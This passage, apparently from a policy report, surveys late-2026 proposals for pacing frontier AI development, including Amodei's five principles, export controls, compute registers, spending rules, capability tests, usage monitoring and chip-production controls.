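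In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) writes that President Xi was promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI to developing countries that weekend. Hsiao adds that Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach.

The White House later changed its position slightly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes its new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and says a White House accord recommended steps similar to his idea of embedded evaluators. Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January.

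Amodei published this second essay on 30 November, with five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block it.
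- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would moderate the rate of progress across the whole industry.

None of these is a limit on owning hardware, though the fifth might eventually need one. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

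Critics attacked the proposals from both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Others thought Dario Amodei had asked for too little. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he says the new offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h.

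Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the more practical criticism that "no one knows what that means". Supporters can claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver, and opponents can accuse them of wanting things they don't want. A possession threshold is at least specific enough to argue about.

### Would rivals overtake a country that limited itself?

Supporters of a halt largely agree with Trump that a country can't safely stop alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So supporters want an agreement that covers every country.

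Slowing American AI development might also slow China's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is true to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, but an American slowdown would not stop a Chinese company that could advance by itself.

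Amodei's answer is to combine limits at home with tighter export controls. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei supports three chip bills in Congress, including the Chip Security Act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how much export controls could achieve. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

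| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforced controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

A high cap would reduce America's compute lead over China. If it halved American compute, a fivefold lead would become 2.5-fold. By 2030, the safety of a national cap would therefore depend heavily on how many chips China could make for itself. The rivalry objection is strong against such a cap, but it hardly applies to a register, which lets every company keep all its chips.

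### Rules based on a developer's size or spending

A government could regulate developers instead of hardware. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying a law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. California's SB 53 already does something similar by reserving its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a rule covers companies that rent all their chips, but not a university that owns a large cluster for climate research.

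A rule based on a company's spending would miss a secret project, because nobody would report the spending. A revenue test would miss a start-up that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything. And as training gets cheaper, smaller companies could build dangerous models without reaching the threshold.

Spending rules would work well with a possession threshold because each provides a check on the other. If a company's accounts showed $2 billion spent on AI servers but it had registered only 5,000 chips, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

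### Rules based on tested capabilities

Testing a model measures its danger more directly than counting chips does. If a small model could help someone build a weapon, a rule based on its capabilities would apply however little compute was used to make it. Better algorithms therefore wouldn't make the rule obsolete, although officials would have to keep updating the tests.

Like any rule that applies only after training, this one may come too late, because somebody may already have stolen the model or used it inside the company. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also warns that larger models may have new abilities that tests fail to detect. A developer hiding a project would not submit its model at all.

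Officials would use a register of hardware to see which owners could train a model worth testing, and the test results to see when the threshold had become too high. Neither measure replaces the other, because officials can't find a hidden cluster by testing models or learn what a model can do from a register.

### Monitoring how owners use their chips

Another approach lets companies own any number of chips but restricts how they use them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. A rule would then cap the share for capability research and let the company use the rest for customers or safety work.

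They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or extremely rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They don't expect this to be enough, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. Growth in compute supports their caution. If the company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did in the year to November 2026, then after about 18 months 15% of it would equal 64% of the starting total.

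Software would give auditors some help in detecting AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, the data centre operators in that case cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work.

Chips could also monitor themselves. In one design, each chip contains 10,000 small security blocks that count down an allowance of computation and stop the chip when it runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Developing such meters would take between 18 months and four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years.

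Monitoring is the most useful addition to a possession threshold. Auditors can check only the chips they know about, and the threshold would help them know where to look. Monitoring would allow harmless work to continue on large clusters, which would make the threshold easier to defend in court and less harmful to research. The main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy.

### Controlling a few production bottlenecks

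Governments could also focus their controls on the few companies that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, which ordinary owners would barely notice. These controls could ensure that new chips contained working meters. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

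Controlling production would not cover the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues consider the drastic solution of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to respond. They chose not to propose this because they wanted to preserve safe use of existing models.

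The bottlenecks may not last either. The more chips China makes for itself, the less anyone can achieve by controlling TSMC. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that production may stay concentrated only about as long as it takes to develop and install the meters. So governments that want to use the bottlenecks would do best to start by recording who buys each new chip. Factories and sellers already have most of that information, and the records would serve as a register of owners if a government later adopted a possession threshold.
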